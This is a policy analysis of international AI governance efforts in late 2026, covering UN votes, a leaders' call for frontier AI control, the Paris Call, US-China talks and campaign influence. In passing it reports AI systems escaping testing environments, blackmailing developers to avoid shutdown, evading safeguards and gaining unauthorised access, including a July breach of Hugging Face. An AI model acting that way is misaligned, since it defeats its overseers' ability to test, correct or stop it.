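On 24 November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved the Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussions of AI for development and leave out military uses. Neither report mentions red lines or treaty talks. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. It will not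 be binding even if it passes.

The draft also requires respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. North Korea supported that wording, which suggests that a general commitment to rights does little to restrict an unwilling government.

The vote showed that states now disagree even about where to discuss AI. In 2024 the Assembly had adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI by consensus. The United States led the first, with China among its 123 co-sponsors, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. In 2026 the United States objected that the Russian draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, thought the draft would influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly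 procedural. Some states may therefore have voted against the draft without opposing international rules for AI.

States did vote on one of the Global Call's example red lines, autonomous weapons. In October, 163 states in another committee supported negotiations on them, but the weapons conference in November agreed on a weaker mandate.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

"A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", led by Norway and Finland and published on 21 September, came closest to the ministerial statement. The version posted by the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa also signed. The text stayed open for signature, which is probably why AI Safety Connect counted more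 than 27 leaders three days later.

The leaders made three requests.

The leaders asked **companies** to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". This is a strange request, because only a government can make testing mandatory. The leaders did not promise in the text to pass laws requiring it at home.

Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

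UN member states should start from the arrangements they already have and "explore creating an international institution". This body would write standards, help states verify compliance, and call them together if AI passed certain levels of capability.

The third request is the most significant because the governments at Bletchley Park in 2023 had not suggested any institution with a role in verification. Campaigners had been asking for one since October 2023, and the leaders of several rich countries were now saying that it was worth considering.

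If a threshold were crossed, however, the new institution would only convene a meeting of states. For example, if it had set a threshold at AI that could run AI research by itself, a company whose model crossed it could continue its research while states talked. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, inspectors could stop a training run. The leaders did not name any thresholds or say what states should do once they met.

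"Explore creating" is also much weaker than a negotiating mandate. A mandate normally names a forum and a subject, as the one for the cybercrime convention did, and often a date for the result. A government can explore an idea by commissioning a study or holding a conference, and the leaders did not say who should begin. To open UN negotiations, they would have needed to put a resolution to the General Assembly, and no such resolution appears to have followed that autumn. Norway, Canada and Australia, which had all signed the call, instead voted against Russia's resolution.

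#### The countries that did not sign

Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. All other countries, including the signatories, share the remaining 10%.

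The signatories still have some influence. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and few AI companies would want to lose the European Union market. Aguirre, responding for the Future of Life Institute, wanted countries to exclude companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. He also asked for licensing, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. Any of the 20 governments could adopt at least the exclusion, licensing and liability measures without American or Chinese consent, although a small country that did so alone might lose access to the best models.

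### Other statements from the autumn

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Main request or promise | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 September | Speech by the UN human rights chief | International red lines | None; a recommendation |
| 21 September | Leaders' call | Testing, shared standards and a possible institution | None; a political declaration |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Outside testing and shared alerts about incidents | None; voluntary promises |
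| November | Talks between Trump and Xi | "Joint guardrails" and human control | None; spoken statements |
| 23 November | Request by the UN Secretary-General | A global framework within a year | None; a request |
| 30 November | Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | None; a proposal |

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, came closest to the Global Call's wording. He asked the countries that host AI development, or belong to its supply chains, to agree on what AI should never be allowed to do (Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). This group would be much smaller than the UN's 193 members but would include the countries that matter most. Türk gave two examples, saying that AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off "is AI that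 is too powerful". A red line defined this way would identify a dangerous system only after it had done something dangerous. Regulators could use it to order a model's withdrawal, but they would need some earlier sign to prevent its development.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, backed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promises are more direct than those in the leaders' call because the companies that would do the testing signed them, but "where appropriate" lets each company decide when testing is needed.

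Guterres made a more ambitious request on 23 November. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The one-year deadline falls about eleven months after the Global Call's deadline.

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree on the Manchester Compact. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, had told the UN Security Council in September that Britain wanted a single set of global standards. The G20's big advantage over the leaders' call is that the United States and China are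 both members. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could remove anything it disliked, and G20 declarations are not treaties. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter. If other governments take the same view, they could all be left waiting for one another.

### The American and Chinese talks

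MIRI's agreement and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty both depend on the United States and China, so talks between the two countries may matter more than any of the larger declarations. Axios reported that after their September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

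The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would be much broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks, so neither government could easily hold the other to it.

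If an AI system from one country broke into computers in the other, officials could use the incident channel to explain that it was an accident. MIRI's researchers had described a route to their treaty that began with a joint declaration and confidential exchanges of information, and the two governments have now set up something like those exchanges. They could also stop there, because a government can want to avoid a crisis with its rival without wanting to limit its own companies.

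### Why governments oppose binding rules

On 22 September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, explained the American government's position to the UN Security Council the next day. He said that worries about control did not justify pausing AI's development or placing it under a "new global governance structure" (AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). He wanted allies to share in the technology's benefits instead.

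This is a better argument against a halt than against the measures in the leaders' call. Reporting a serious incident to other governments would not delay a cancer drug by much. But the administration also opposes compulsory rules at home. An executive order of 2 June lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release, and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. A treaty requiring tests before release would therefore hold American companies to a rule that their own government had just declined to impose.

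The United States has also offered other countries an alternative. In June, the US and 34 other nations signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. At the same meeting, Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined a related American initiative on chip and mineral supply chains. All four were represented in the leaders' call three months later. They evidently saw no conflict between the initiative and the call, which is reasonable while neither is binding. But a treaty that cut off chip supplies to non-members would force them to choose.

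China's objection is different. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should be free to choose their AI technology and should promote open-source models, and he warned against "digital hegemony" and a "petty us-vs.-them clique". China does support some international institutions. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. An agreement that founds an international organisation is normally a treaty, so this may be the most formal new AI institution of the year. But Chinese officials present it as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation. A treaty that capped training compute would eventually stop the release of the more powerful open models that China wants others to use.

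Many developing countries worry more about never having much AI than about losing control of it. In the debate on the Russian draft, Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful role in creating AI and writing its rules. Zambia abstained because the poorest countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue. Such countries could see a cap on frontier AI as an attempt by the leading countries to preserve their lead. Campaigners can reply that a cap would hold back the leaders most, since nobody else is near it. That is true of computing power, but a cap would not pay for data centres in countries like Zambia, and governments that ranked capacity-building first may want something in return for signing.

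### How much did the campaigns cause?

The leaders' call does not mention the Global Call or any other campaign. Its stated reasons for acting are that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that "leading scientists and executives" were warning about the pace of development. The first reason fairly clearly refers to events like the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The breach also led 15 American state attorneys general to demand that evidence be preserved.

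The timing also suggests that incidents and company warnings mattered more. The Global Call had been public for a year without persuading governments to start talks. Then the breach occurred, and a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could escape human control. The resignation caused a furore, according to AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei appealed for a coordinated slowdown, and the leaders published their call nine days later. Some of this timing is coincidence, because heads of government gather in New York every September and like to make announcements there.

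Miliband told the Security Council that technology leaders were warning "in stark terms" against leaving them to prevent a disaster alone, and that governments could not ignore them "because they are right". Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had spoken at the meeting. A warning from the head of an AI company is harder to dismiss than one from a campaigner because the company has money to lose, though it may also hope to influence the rules.

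Several UN officials held similar views before the campaigns began. According to Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, Guterres first called for controls on AI in 2017. In June 2023, four months before the first treaty letter, he spoke favourably of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. In 2021, Türk's office had asked for a moratorium on high-risk systems.

Some evidence suggests that the campaigns did have influence. Türk and Guterres both used the phrase "red lines", which the Global Call had done a lot to popularise. Officials from Finland and Singapore had spoken at the event where its organisers presented it in September 2025, and both countries' leaders signed the call a year later. Officials from India and South Korea also spoke at that event, but their leaders were not among the original signatories. The scientists whose warnings the leaders cited may well include people like Bengio,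 who had signed almost every letter. If so, the campaigns had some indirect influence, by making such warnings familiar and respectable before the incidents made them urgent.

The September text is perhaps the best evidence. Its requests for testing, common standards and incident reports closely match what Amodei, Altman and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for at the Security Council two days later. The text omits the measures that campaigners wanted and most companies did not, such as a compute cap, a prohibition on superintelligence or a halt to recursive self-improvement. Governments might have chosen the easier measures regardless of who proposed them. Only the possible international institution resembles something treaty campaigners had sought for three years, and the leaders agreed only to explore it.
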